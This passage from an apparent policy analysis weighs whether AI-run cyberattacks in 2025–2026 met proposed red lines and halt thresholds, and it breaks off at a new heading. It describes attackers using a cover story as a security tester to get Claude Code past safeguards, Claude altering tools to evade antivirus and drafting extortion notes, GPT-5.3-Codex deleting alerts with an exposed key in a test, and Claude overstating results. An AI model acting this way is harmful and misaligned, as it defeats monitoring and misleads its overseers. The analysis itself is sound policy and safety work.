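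In June 2026, Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques in 13 of the catalogue's 14 categories. It received the maximum risk score of 100, although several actors with low scores used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues concluded that GTG-1002 stood out because of how it used an agent to link the techniques together, which the catalogue has no entry for.

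This is a good reason not to measure autonomy by counting techniques. But the score of 100 doesn't measure it either, because it combines how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have. The score also isn't an independent check, since Klein's team had investigated the original case. The comparison with the other accounts is more informative. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 per cent, had used AI for lateral movement, so GTG-1002's use of it inside victims' networks was unusual even among the attackers Anthropic caught.

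### Attacks without the gates

In 2026 some attackers did without the human approvals that GTG-1002's operators had kept. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which varied widely in autonomy. A Russian espionage group had Claude run commands inside victims' networks, but a person chose each target. A criminal labelled GTG-50020, by contrast, ran a system that looked for flaws in live websites and exploited them in the same run, with no human supervision and no approval step before exploitation.

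Other cases from the same period show agents working for longer and with less supervision. After a criminal linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens in about 34 hours. The tokens belonged to more than 40 organisations and gave access to accounts without a password. A group of Chinese-speaking operators had agents search for flaws in security products while the operators were away, whereas GTG-1002 worked during office hours. A lone French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, a better rate than GTG-1002's handful out of 30, although political parties and think-tanks may well be easier to break into than large technology companies.

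People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the stolen data into money. Anthropic found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

Building a framework had also become less of an obstacle. Several of the attackers used PentAGI or similar public software, which provides much of what GTG-1002's programmers had to build themselves. An attacker who downloads such a framework avoids most of the human work that Klein called the hardest part.

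OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a hacker whose autonomous attacks failed because they could not get past the targets' login checks. The hacker's manual attacks succeeded. This is a single second-hand account, but it is consistent with Anthropic's view in 2025 that an agent's unreliability was an obstacle to full autonomy.

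Google was slower than Anthropic to announce a milestone. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours. Even after that, Google said in September 2026 that it had not observed a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. By that standard, GTG-1002 was not fully autonomous.

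On 16 November Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that it had found a fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Google calls exploit_agent. The system watches for patches to widely used software, infers the flaw from each patch, writes an exploit and runs it. Google believes no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server indicated that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

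People had built exploit_agent and given it access to AI models, so even this attack was autonomous only once it started. It exploited flaws that already had patches, so it could work only against sites that had not updated. According to Google, such tools leave obvious traces because they give up stealth for speed.

National agencies reported similar attacks later that month. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that AI agents had broken into Swiss organisations in four of five confirmed attacks. The Swiss cybersecurity agency said that such agents find weaknesses and attack on their own, and switch methods when a defence responds. Italy's national response team directly observed agents running in parallel without human input and breaking into many systems within a few hours. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber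 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as cautioning that none of the weaknesses was new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no ability they would otherwise lack.

The later attacks show that an AI-run intrusion can work without authorisation gates, at least against poorly maintained systems. But the later attackers had newer models and better frameworks, so their attacks don't show that Claude could have worked without those gates in September 2025.

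GTG-1002's campaign probably counts as autonomous if the word means that a system does nearly all the skilled work while a person supervises, although only Anthropic knows how often the operators had to correct Claude. The campaign doesn't meet stricter definitions, such as one in which nobody has to take part once the attack has started, OpenAI's "without human intervention", or the branch of Critical in which a person supplies only a goal. A stricter definition seems better for a red line, since the special danger of an autonomous attacker is that it can continue when nobody is there to approve the next step. The campaign is not good evidence that Claude could have attacked without the operators, because Claude often overstated its results. It doesn't prove that Claude couldn't, either, since the operators may have kept the approval steps out of caution rather than need.

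## How much harm the AI-run intrusions did

The GTG-1002 spies demanded no money, so there is no figure from their campaign to compare with a threshold for financial loss. The extortionist whom Anthropic had labelled GTG-2002 three months earlier demanded specific sums, but even if every victim had paid, the total would have been a tiny fraction of what OpenAI calls severe harm or California law treats as a catastrophe.

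### The extortion campaign of GTG-2002

According to Anthropic, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. A defence contractor and a financial institution were among those that lost data. Claude Code copied sensitive data, and the criminal threatened to publish it unless the victim paid in Bitcoin, instead of locking the victim's files as ordinary ransomware does.

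The operator directed the work mostly through a file of standing instructions that Claude Code used in every session. The file contained a cover story that the operator was a security tester working under support contracts, along with preferred attack methods and rules for ranking targets. Anthropic also published a simulated session summary of the case. In it, the operator supplies the access details for a company's network, has disabled confirmations, and wants Claude to move on to the next victim when it finishes. If that session is typical, this campaign had fewer steps that needed human approval than GTG-1002's.

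Inside the networks, Claude looked for the servers that control logins and databases, and extracted several sets of credentials. It altered a tunnelling tool, used to carry hidden traffic in and out of a network, so that Windows' built-in antivirus wouldn't recognise it. When the first attempts failed, it suggested others, and the criminal had it disguise malicious programs as Microsoft's own. It then sorted the stolen data, which included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by US arms-export rules.

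Claude also used the victims' stolen financial records to set each ransom, then wrote notes that cited the victim's exact finances, its number of employees and the regulations it might have broken. The notes appeared on victims' machines at startup and gave deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. For victims who might not pay, Claude drew up "profit plans" with other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it.

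Anthropic says Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into networks and which data to take. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein saying Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But Anthropic's account of the break-ins describes Claude's role as operational support and real-time guidance, which sounds more like a person and a model working together. Anthropic didn't give a percentage for Claude's share of the work, though it later did for GTG-1002.

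Most of the ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't say whether any victims paid, and the Japan Times report on the demands doesn't mention a payment either. No ransom payments are therefore known, although some victims may have paid without disclosing it.

### Ransoms compared with the published figures

If all 17 organisations had received and paid a demand for $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. At $75,000 each, it would have been about $1.3 million. The higher figure doesn't account for the few demands above $500,000, but it is probably an overestimate, because Anthropic doesn't say that every victim received a demand.

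OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even $100 billion is about 11,800 times $8.5 million.

California has a much lower figure. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. One billion dollars is still about 118 times $8.5 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the same figures and adds that the harm must come from a single incident, so seventeen separate extortions might not count together.

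According to the Assembly's analysis of California's SB 53, an autonomous cyber attack is one of the ways a catastrophic incident can come about, but the incident must still cause the deaths, injuries or losses the law specifies. An autonomous break-in that cost its victim $1 million would not be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's explanation of the law, *California's SB 53*, lists a cyber attack "without meaningful human intervention" as if it were a catastrophe in its own right.

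Victims of an attack may also have to rebuild systems, notify patients, pay fines and defend lawsuits, whether or not they pay the ransom. But the 17 organisations would have had to lose an average of $59 million each for the total to reach $1 billion, and $5.9 billion each for it to reach $100 billion. The first seems unlikely for most of them and the second is hardly conceivable. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries. The criminal's decision not to encrypt files may have helped prevent harm to patients, since a hospital that loses access to its records may have to delay treatment.

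Many small attacks could still add up to $1 billion, the equivalent of 2,000 ransoms of $500,000. At 17 victims a month, one operator would need almost ten years to reach that total, but 118 operators at the same pace would need a month. California's rule could exclude these attacks because it applies to a single incident, while OpenAI's definition has no such limit.

The Beijing red line gives no figure for "serious financial losses", so one paid ransom could qualify on a loose reading. But the scientists listed it alongside a red line on weapons of mass destruction, which suggests they had far larger losses in mind.

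### Larger losses by late 2026

AI-assisted thefts from Indian lenders in 2026 appear to have cost several times as much as GTG-2002 could have collected. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, put the losses at more than 300 crore (3 billion) rupees, or $30 million to $35 million at 85 to 100 rupees to the dollar. It blamed Chinese hackers who used automated methods against small, weakly protected lenders. Jagran's *साइबर ठगों के निशाने पर फाइनेंस कंपनियां* (2026), in Hindi, reported that 12 finance companies around Delhi had lost more than 65 crore (650 million) rupees in three months. The thieves took an average of at least $540,000 per company, slightly more than the maximum GTG-2002 usually demanded.

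The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's cybercrime centre described "multi-crore" unauthorised transactions, but CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, did not reveal the victims' total losses. In some cases the attackers changed business records or approval settings, and the company's normal payment process then sent the money without raising an alarm. CERT-In said AI agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours.

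It is less clear how much of the loss AI caused. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers' tools carried out large parts of the process with minimal human intervention. But CERT-In said some of its evidence of AI agents came from a separate investigation, not from the fraudulent payments. It also hadn't attributed those payments to any group. The thefts are the best evidence so far of large losses from mainly AI-run attacks, but nobody has published a breakdown of which thefts the agents carried out.

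The FBI blamed North Korea for a much bigger theft at the end of October 2026, when hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance put its loss at about $6.3 billion. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts suspect the hackers used AI to research targets and deceive employees, but that nobody has confirmed it. Investigators believe the attackers got in through an engineer's laptop. The FBI has also linked the group to a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Losses can therefore exceed California's figure without any proof that AI ran the attack, and the size of a loss is weak evidence of what a model can do.

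The table compares these amounts with California's figure and with $100 billion, the low stand-in for OpenAI's.

| Case | Amount | Share of $1 billion | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, if 17 victims each paid $75,000 | $1.3 million | 0.13% | 0.0013% |
| GTG-2002, if 17 victims each paid $500,000 | $8.5 million | 0.85% | 0.0085% |
| Thefts from Indian lenders, 2026 | $30–35 million | 3–3.5% | 0.03–0.035% |
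| Binance theft, 2026 (use of AI unconfirmed) | $6.3 billion | 630% | 6.3% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 1,000% | 10% |

Demands have also grown. According to Anthropic, the Russian-speaking criminal GTG-50020, whose system attacked websites without an approval step, sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. That is at least three times GTG-2002's usual maximum demand, but it is again an asking price, not a confirmed loss.

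### What a loss figure leaves out

The size of a ransom demand is a poor measure of an attacker's ability because it also depends on what the victim can afford. Claude set GTG-2002's demands partly by analyzing the victims' finances, so a small charity would have received a small demand even if Claude had taken over its entire network.

The access could also have allowed worse damage. Anthropic's simulated report on a break-in at a government financial institution lists what the criminal could do next, including destroying backups, encrypting the whole network and altering customers' records. Claude may have exaggerated, as it often did for GTG-1002. But if even part of the list was accurate, the criminal could have done more damage and chose not to, and another criminal with the same access might do it.

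In July 2026, a ransomware operation called JadePuffer encrypted a victim's data. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a report in Ukrainian, describes how an AI agent entered a server through a known flaw, moved to a database server, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote the ransom note. Sysdig, the security company that found the attack, later clarified that a person had chosen the victim and supplied the infrastructure and the database credentials. The report mentions no payment, so a threshold based on money would exclude the case, even though an agent did the technical work of a destructive attack.

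Losses can also understate a model's ability when somebody stops the attack. If a company bans an attacker's account an hour before the attacker would have emptied a bank, the loss is zero, but the model is as capable as it would have been had the ban come an hour later. To judge the model's ability, investigators would have to establish how far the attack had got and what obstacles remained.

The harm from espionage is harder to price than the harm from extortion because the victim keeps the original files and usually receives no ransom demand. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report, stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The manufacturer still has the software and may never lose a sale. If the theft helps Russian forces defeat the drone, soldiers could die, perhaps years later, and tracing their deaths to the stolen files would be very difficult.

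The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals could price such records by what a thief can earn from them, but that price wouldn't measure what the people in them stand to lose. The harm from GTG-1002 is also hard to value, since Anthropic has published no value for the data that group took. The Beijing statement's phrase "or equivalent harm" could cover these cases but provides no way to convert the harm into money. California's figure covers property damage or loss, and a copied file is arguably neither.

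### Whether a condition should wait for harm

A condition that requires actual losses takes effect only after somebody has suffered them. That is too late for the harms that OpenAI tracks, because the company selects abilities whose severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It also writes that safeguards may be necessary against harms that "have never been realized".

Counting the losses causes a further delay. Mathrubhumi put them at more than 300 crore rupees. A day later, VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026) reported that India's central bank was asking lenders to prove that they complied with existing rules. More than three weeks later, CERT-In still had not published a total. A developer waiting for an official figure could train a more capable model in the meantime. If the developer had released the first model's weights, attackers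 might also have copies that nobody can recall.

A good argument for a harm test is that, without one, a condition could stop AI development over ordinary crime. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis, in which 84 per cent of ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI. Victims may often be guessing, because they see the results of an attack but not how the attacker worked. But even if the true share were half as large, a condition triggered by any harmful use of AI in hacking would be met constantly.

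A halt trigger based on the number of break-ins would give too much weight to minor crimes. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that a hacker's agents allegedly breached more than 100 companies' websites for about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. The low cost is alarming, but such a trigger would rank this campaign above one successful attack on a power grid. A halt is expensive, and if minor crimes kept triggering it, developers and governments would soon look for ways around it.

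Both problems become smaller if the condition concerns the harm a system *could* cause. A $75,000 ransom would not trigger a halt by itself, and a halt would not have to wait for a billion-dollar loss. Requirements about autonomy and hardened targets would also exclude much ordinary crime. But somebody would have to estimate the possible damage using evidence from tests and limited attacks, and a developer would have a strong interest in a low estimate. A published figure, such as California's $1 billion, would at least make clear what level of damage the estimate should be compared with.

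The actual harm from the AI-run intrusions of 2025 was far below OpenAI's and California's figures. Describing it as "serious financial losses" in the Beijing statement's sense would require assuming ransom payments or clean-up costs that Anthropic did not report. The thefts from Indian lenders in 2026 fit that description much better, if AI agents did most of the work.

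## Whether any episode met a proposed condition

No episode of 2024–2025 clearly met any of the proposed cyber conditions. Several arguably met one, but none of the conditions they arguably met firmly requires a developer to halt.

The grid treats each condition as covering the system involved, although a company's policy binds only its own models. "Not met" means that what the system did falls short of what the condition describes. The conditions concern abilities, so the system may still have had the ability in question. "Not known" means that the published facts don't settle whether the condition was met.

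| Condition | Big Sleep, o3 and DARPA's contest | XBOW on HackerOne | GTG-2002 (extortion) | GTG-1002 (espionage) | Halt required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Not met: attacked nobody | Not met: stopped after proving flaws | Not known: losses unpublished | Arguably met: if supervised work is autonomous and the theft is serious harm | No procedure |
| OpenAI, High | Not met: no exploits | Arguably met: found and exploited flaws, mostly in single websites | Not known: victims' defences unpublished | Arguably met: broke into a few organisations, with approvals | No |
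| OpenAI, Critical: zero-day exploits | Not met: no exploits | Not met: few critical systems, if any | Not met: relied heavily on stolen credentials | Not met: people approved exploitation | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical: novel attacks | Not met: no attack | Not met: no whole attack | Not met: operator supplied methods | Not met: known tools, human approvals | Yes |
| Meta, break-in | Not met: no attack | Not met: no whole attack | Not met: sought out vulnerable devices | Not met: people approved key steps | Yes, at Critical |
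| Meta, zero-days | Not met: no exploits | Not met: mostly flaws in single websites | Not met: no zero-days reported | Not met: none reported in popular software | Yes, at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, autonomy, February 2025 | Not met: no attack | Not met: no whole attack | Arguably met: at least 17 organisations in a month | Arguably met: did the work of about ten people | Possible |
| Google DeepMind, uplift, February 2025 | Not met: no attack | Not met: no high-impact attack | Not known: savings unpublished | Arguably met: if one operator replaced ten | Possible |

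The grid omits the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's policy because neither contained a cyber threshold that a model could reach. It also omits Google DeepMind's September 2025 level because applying it requires an estimate of expected harm, which nobody has published for these episodes.

The bottom right-hand verdict is the least expected, because it comes from a policy that had nothing to do with Claude. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives examples of "high impact" attacks under the February uplift level. One is stealing sensitive information from an organisation with strong security, which fits at least some of GTG-1002's targets. The level also required the attack to become at least ten times cheaper than it would be with 2024 AI tools. If Claude replaced a team of ten, as Klein estimated, labour became ten times cheaper with one operator but only five times cheaper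 with two, before counting the cost of building the framework. Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the level on 22 September, about a week after Anthropic detected the campaign, saying it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

### The argument that AI crossed the Beijing red line

Someone who thinks that AI crossed a red line in 2025, and that development should therefore have stopped, needs three premises:

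1. The red line forbids an ability.
2. An episode shows that a deployed system had the ability.
3. Crossing a red line calls for a halt.

The phrase "able to" in the Beijing statement supports the first premise. So does IDAIS's demand that developers "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the line. That demand would make little sense if a system could cross the line only by attacking someone.

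But a ban on an ability is hard to apply without a way to measure it, and the scientists knew they didn't have one. Their statement called for methods to "operationalize" the red lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. A year and a half later, more than 300 prominent figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which was still asking for international red lines to be established. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that closed sessions at the 2025 Athens Roundtable explored diplomatic routes to "measurable and enforceable" thresholds. The first premise still holds, because some cases would clearly cross even a vague line. An agent that emptied a large bank without help would cross it, but it is unclear whether GTG-1002's campaign did.

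A defender of the second premise can argue that the Beijing line refers to an AI *system*, which may include more than the model. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* describes tests of Incalmo, a toolkit that helps language models attack networks. Models using the toolkit fully compromised 5 of 10 test networks and partially compromised 4 more, but failed almost completely without it. On this reading, Claude should be judged together with the framework that GTG-1002 built around it. Together they broke into real organisations while people contributed a few minutes of review at a time. If developers bear the burden of proof, any doubt about whether the system could have succeeded without those reviews counts against Anthropic.

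Nobody ran the attack without people making some of the decisions. Jeff Sims, quoted by AI Risk Explorer, called it "definitely an advancement towards autonomous cyber combatants" but "still gated by human reasoning". He expected machines to take over those decisions soon.

The burden of proof doesn't help much either. It belongs to a regulatory scheme that no government had adopted, and applying it could show only that Anthropic had failed to prove Claude safe, not that Claude had the forbidden ability. The harm is also uncertain, since nobody has put a value on what the spies took. Treating the framework as part of the system is a problem too, because the attackers built it, and a halt at Anthropic would not have stopped them from improving it.

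In support of the third premise, a red line would have little purpose if crossing it had no consequences. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Lab, requires "suspension of development and/or deployment" for a model in the red zone until its developer has adequately reduced the risk. The Beijing scientists likewise wanted to prevent the development of systems that breach their lines, and it would be odd to forbid building such a system but let a company keep improving one.

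However, the Beijing statement doesn't contain that rule, and even the Shanghai wording would let a developer withdraw a model from users and keep training it. The industry's usual response is milder. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes a threshold as the point at which a developer adds safeguards.

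The argument therefore depends on loose readings of "autonomously" and "equivalent harm", and on a rule about halting that the scientists did not write. Someone could defend all three, but they would be arguing for what the red line should require.

### Who saw a turning point, and who denied a crossing

Those most struck by the attacks of 2025 tended to describe a turning point rather than a red line. Anthropic wrote that cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point", with models now "genuinely useful" for both attack and defence. It cited, among other evidence, tests in which cyber abilities had doubled in six months. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, calling the abuse of Claude and probably of other models "chilling stuff that we've been expecting for years". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic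 Hack Is Just the Beginning* also describes a shift in 2025, before which most security professionals thought AI was helping defenders more than attackers.

None of these statements implies that AI could attack without people, because a model can be very useful to a spy who still has to check its work. In *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the law firm Paul, Weiss took Claude's invented results to mean that a fully autonomous attack was unlikely for now.

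The most explicit denial came from Shanghai AI Lab, before either Claude campaign was public. The lab tested 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and concluded that none had crossed a red line in any area. In cyber offence, none had crossed even the "yellow line", an early-warning level. The tests included turning a flaw into a working exploit, and capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a server and retrieve hidden text. But the testing ended on 10 July 2025 and did not include GTG-1002's framework. The conclusion is good evidence about the models as tested but much weaker evidence about what attackers could build with them, given how much the Incalmo toolkit improved results.

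In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that attacks run autonomously from start to finish "have not been reported" and, more strongly, that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously". They described one real incident as semi-autonomous, with people intervening only at critical decisions. The better support for the stronger claim comes from research in which agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors. The absence of reports doesn't establish it, because victims may not know how an attacker worked.

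This evidence is limited, since Bengio and colleagues noted that outsiders had reportedly drawn greater cyber abilities from some models than pre-release tests had found. But a later result supports their caution about 2025. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No model before Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had completed it.

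### What the developers' own tests found

When OpenAI published its thresholds in April 2025, it said that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cyber risks, even without safeguards. Test scores rose quickly over the next ten months, but the ratings changed only once.

| Date | Model | Selected results | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 12 hard challenges | Alert threshold reached; critical level not reached |
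| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 27% on capture-the-flag exercises | Below High |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 hard challenges; 0 of 13 whole attacks | Alert threshold reached; critical level not reached |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% on capture-the-flag exercises | Below High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% on exploiting flaws in web applications | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% on exploiting flaws in web applications | Treated as High |

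Google's alert threshold is an early warning, set well below the "critical capability level" at which Google DeepMind's policy requires stronger measures. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift, so Google began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

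Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows why Gemini 3 Pro's much higher score did not change its rating. The 12 hard challenges each tested one difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google had expected these to become too easy for its models and commissioned 13 new ones, each simulating an attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro had at least ten attempts at each new challenge, and one success would have counted, but it solved none from start to finish. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was stronger at cyber tasks but also stayed between the alert threshold and the critical level, according to the model card quoted by ConductAtlas.

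*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, December 2025) reported that OpenAI's models had nearly tripled their scores on capture-the-flag challenges in three months. These scores are a poor measure of reliability because they estimate how often a model would solve a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 72 per cent chance of doing so (1 − 0.9¹²), but in a real attack it would fail nine times for each success, and each failure might alert the defenders.

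The security company Irregular, an outside tester, did not find the same leap. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), Irregular judged the model's offensive abilities similar to GPT-5's or slightly weaker. The model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. The results may differ partly because OpenAI let the model work through as many as ten context windows, the stretches of text that a model can handle at once, whereas Irregular had little time to experiment with this feature.

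OpenAI's Fouad Matin gave a similar explanation in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. He said the main driver was the models' ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. But he also said that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". If he was right, the jump from 27 to 76 per cent was mostly progress against undefended targets, and it moved the models less far towards Critical than it appears to.

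In December 2025, OpenAI warned that it was planning as though each new model could reach its High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* still placed that model below the threshold. Two months later, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests, and OpenAI could no longer rule the rating out. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87 per cent on OpenAI's consistency test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent, so the boundary may lie between those scores.

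The third test, Cyber Range, uses emulated networks and comes closest to a real intrusion. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, its first attempts set off so many alerts that the network locked it out. It then found a key in a log that OpenAI's staff had exposed by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. Once OpenAI removed the key, the model could no longer complete the scenario. It also solved none of the tasks in a separate test by Irregular, which covered multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

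OpenAI acknowledged that the emulated networks do not represent a hardened target, which would have active defences and monitoring that could disrupt an attack. The Critical threshold explicitly requires success against hardened systems, so even a perfect score on these tests would not have shown that a model had reached it.

### Real misuse below the halt thresholds

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had helped spies break into several organisations in the GTG-1002 campaign. Five days later, OpenAI published its finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not High in cyber capability. Google reported the same month that Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of the simulated attacks in Google's tests.

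The findings are consistent because the tests measured whether a model could attack alone, while the spies had people checking the model's work. The 2026 edition of the Shanghai report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, calls these two routes to harm "autonomy" and "uplift". OpenAI wrote that a consistent pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", is incompatible with the large-scale operations that define its High rating. By that standard, Claude's exaggerated findings and useless credentials would presumably have kept it below High. But GTG-1002's operators could discard the bad results and use the good ones, so a model too unreliable for a High rating may still be reliable enough for espionage.

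In its December warning, OpenAI described High more loosely, as including models that "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". Claude's work for GTG-1002 comes much closer to meeting that description than to meeting the framework's wording about automation. But in the February system card, OpenAI returned to the framework's wording and tested the model against it.

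None of these ratings applied to Claude, since Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. The company released Claude Opus 4 at a stricter safety level than any earlier model, as Bengio and colleagues report, but it did so out of concern about weapons rather than cyber attacks.

A cyber threshold like OpenAI's High would probably have changed Anthropic's safeguards but not its training. After a handful of successful intrusions, Anthropic would have found it hard to rule out that Claude had reached High. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that out, but still released the model, with conversation monitoring and identity checks for people who often used its riskier cyber abilities. For the GTG-1002 campaign to trigger a halt, Anthropic would have needed a rule that stopped development once a model gave attackers substantial help, even if people still made the important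 decisions. None of the developers' policies in force in 2025 contained a firm rule of that kind.

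## What counts as a halt, and the pause of August 2026

OpenAI's 2025 policy required the company to "halt further development" when a model reached the Critical level, but it didn't define "development". Training a model, testing it, letting staff use it and selling it are separate activities, and a company can stop one while continuing the others.

Strictly defined, a halt is a period in which a developer does no training that would improve a given model or any other model at least as capable. The definition includes other models because a company could otherwise stop work on one model and train a stronger successor. Anthropic's 2025 rule on pausing was similarly broad. Testing and work on safeguards can continue during a halt, since without them the developer could never show that it was safe to resume.

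### Measures short of a halt

| Measure | What stops | What continues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts | Use by people the developer has caught | Everyone else's use, and all training | Anthropic, after the GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 campaigns |
| Adding misuse detection | Requests that the detector blocks | Other use, and all training | Anthropic, after the same campaigns |
| Limiting release to chosen users | Use by the general public | Use by the chosen customers, and all training | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
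| Government limits on access | Use by people the government excludes | Other use, and all training | US export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
| Pausing some training | The runs or activities the developer names | Other training, and sales | OpenAI, summer 2026 |
| Halt | All training that improves the model or its equals | Testing and work on safeguards | None of these cases |

Anthropic's responses to the two intrusion campaigns of 2025 did not stop it from developing Claude. The flaws that Big Sleep, o3 and the contest systems found led to software repairs, which placed no limits on the AI systems.

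OpenAI began limiting access at the end of 2025, as its models' test scores rose. TechInformed reports that it planned to offer stronger cyber abilities to vetted customers who work on defence, and was testing Aardvark, an agent that scans code and proposes repairs, with a private group. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a whole model, Mythos Preview, to technology and cybersecurity companies it had picked, because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reports that no AI company had done this with a new model before. By June OpenAI had a comparable product, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes as available only to vetted security companies and researchers.

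Restricting release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but it does nothing to prevent accidents inside the company, where staff test the model without the safeguards that apply to customers.

The US government also limited access in 2026. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). Anthropic said it had added strong safeguards against the misuse of Fable for cyber attacks. If the government lifted the controls because of those safeguards, the episode worked much like an if-then commitment enforced by a government. But export controls restrict who may receive a product, so Anthropic could continue training during the 18 days.

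Other government measures from that summer were not halts either. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. That requirement is different from a duty to stop training. In August the European Union gained powers to inspect models due for release there, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

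### What OpenAI stopped

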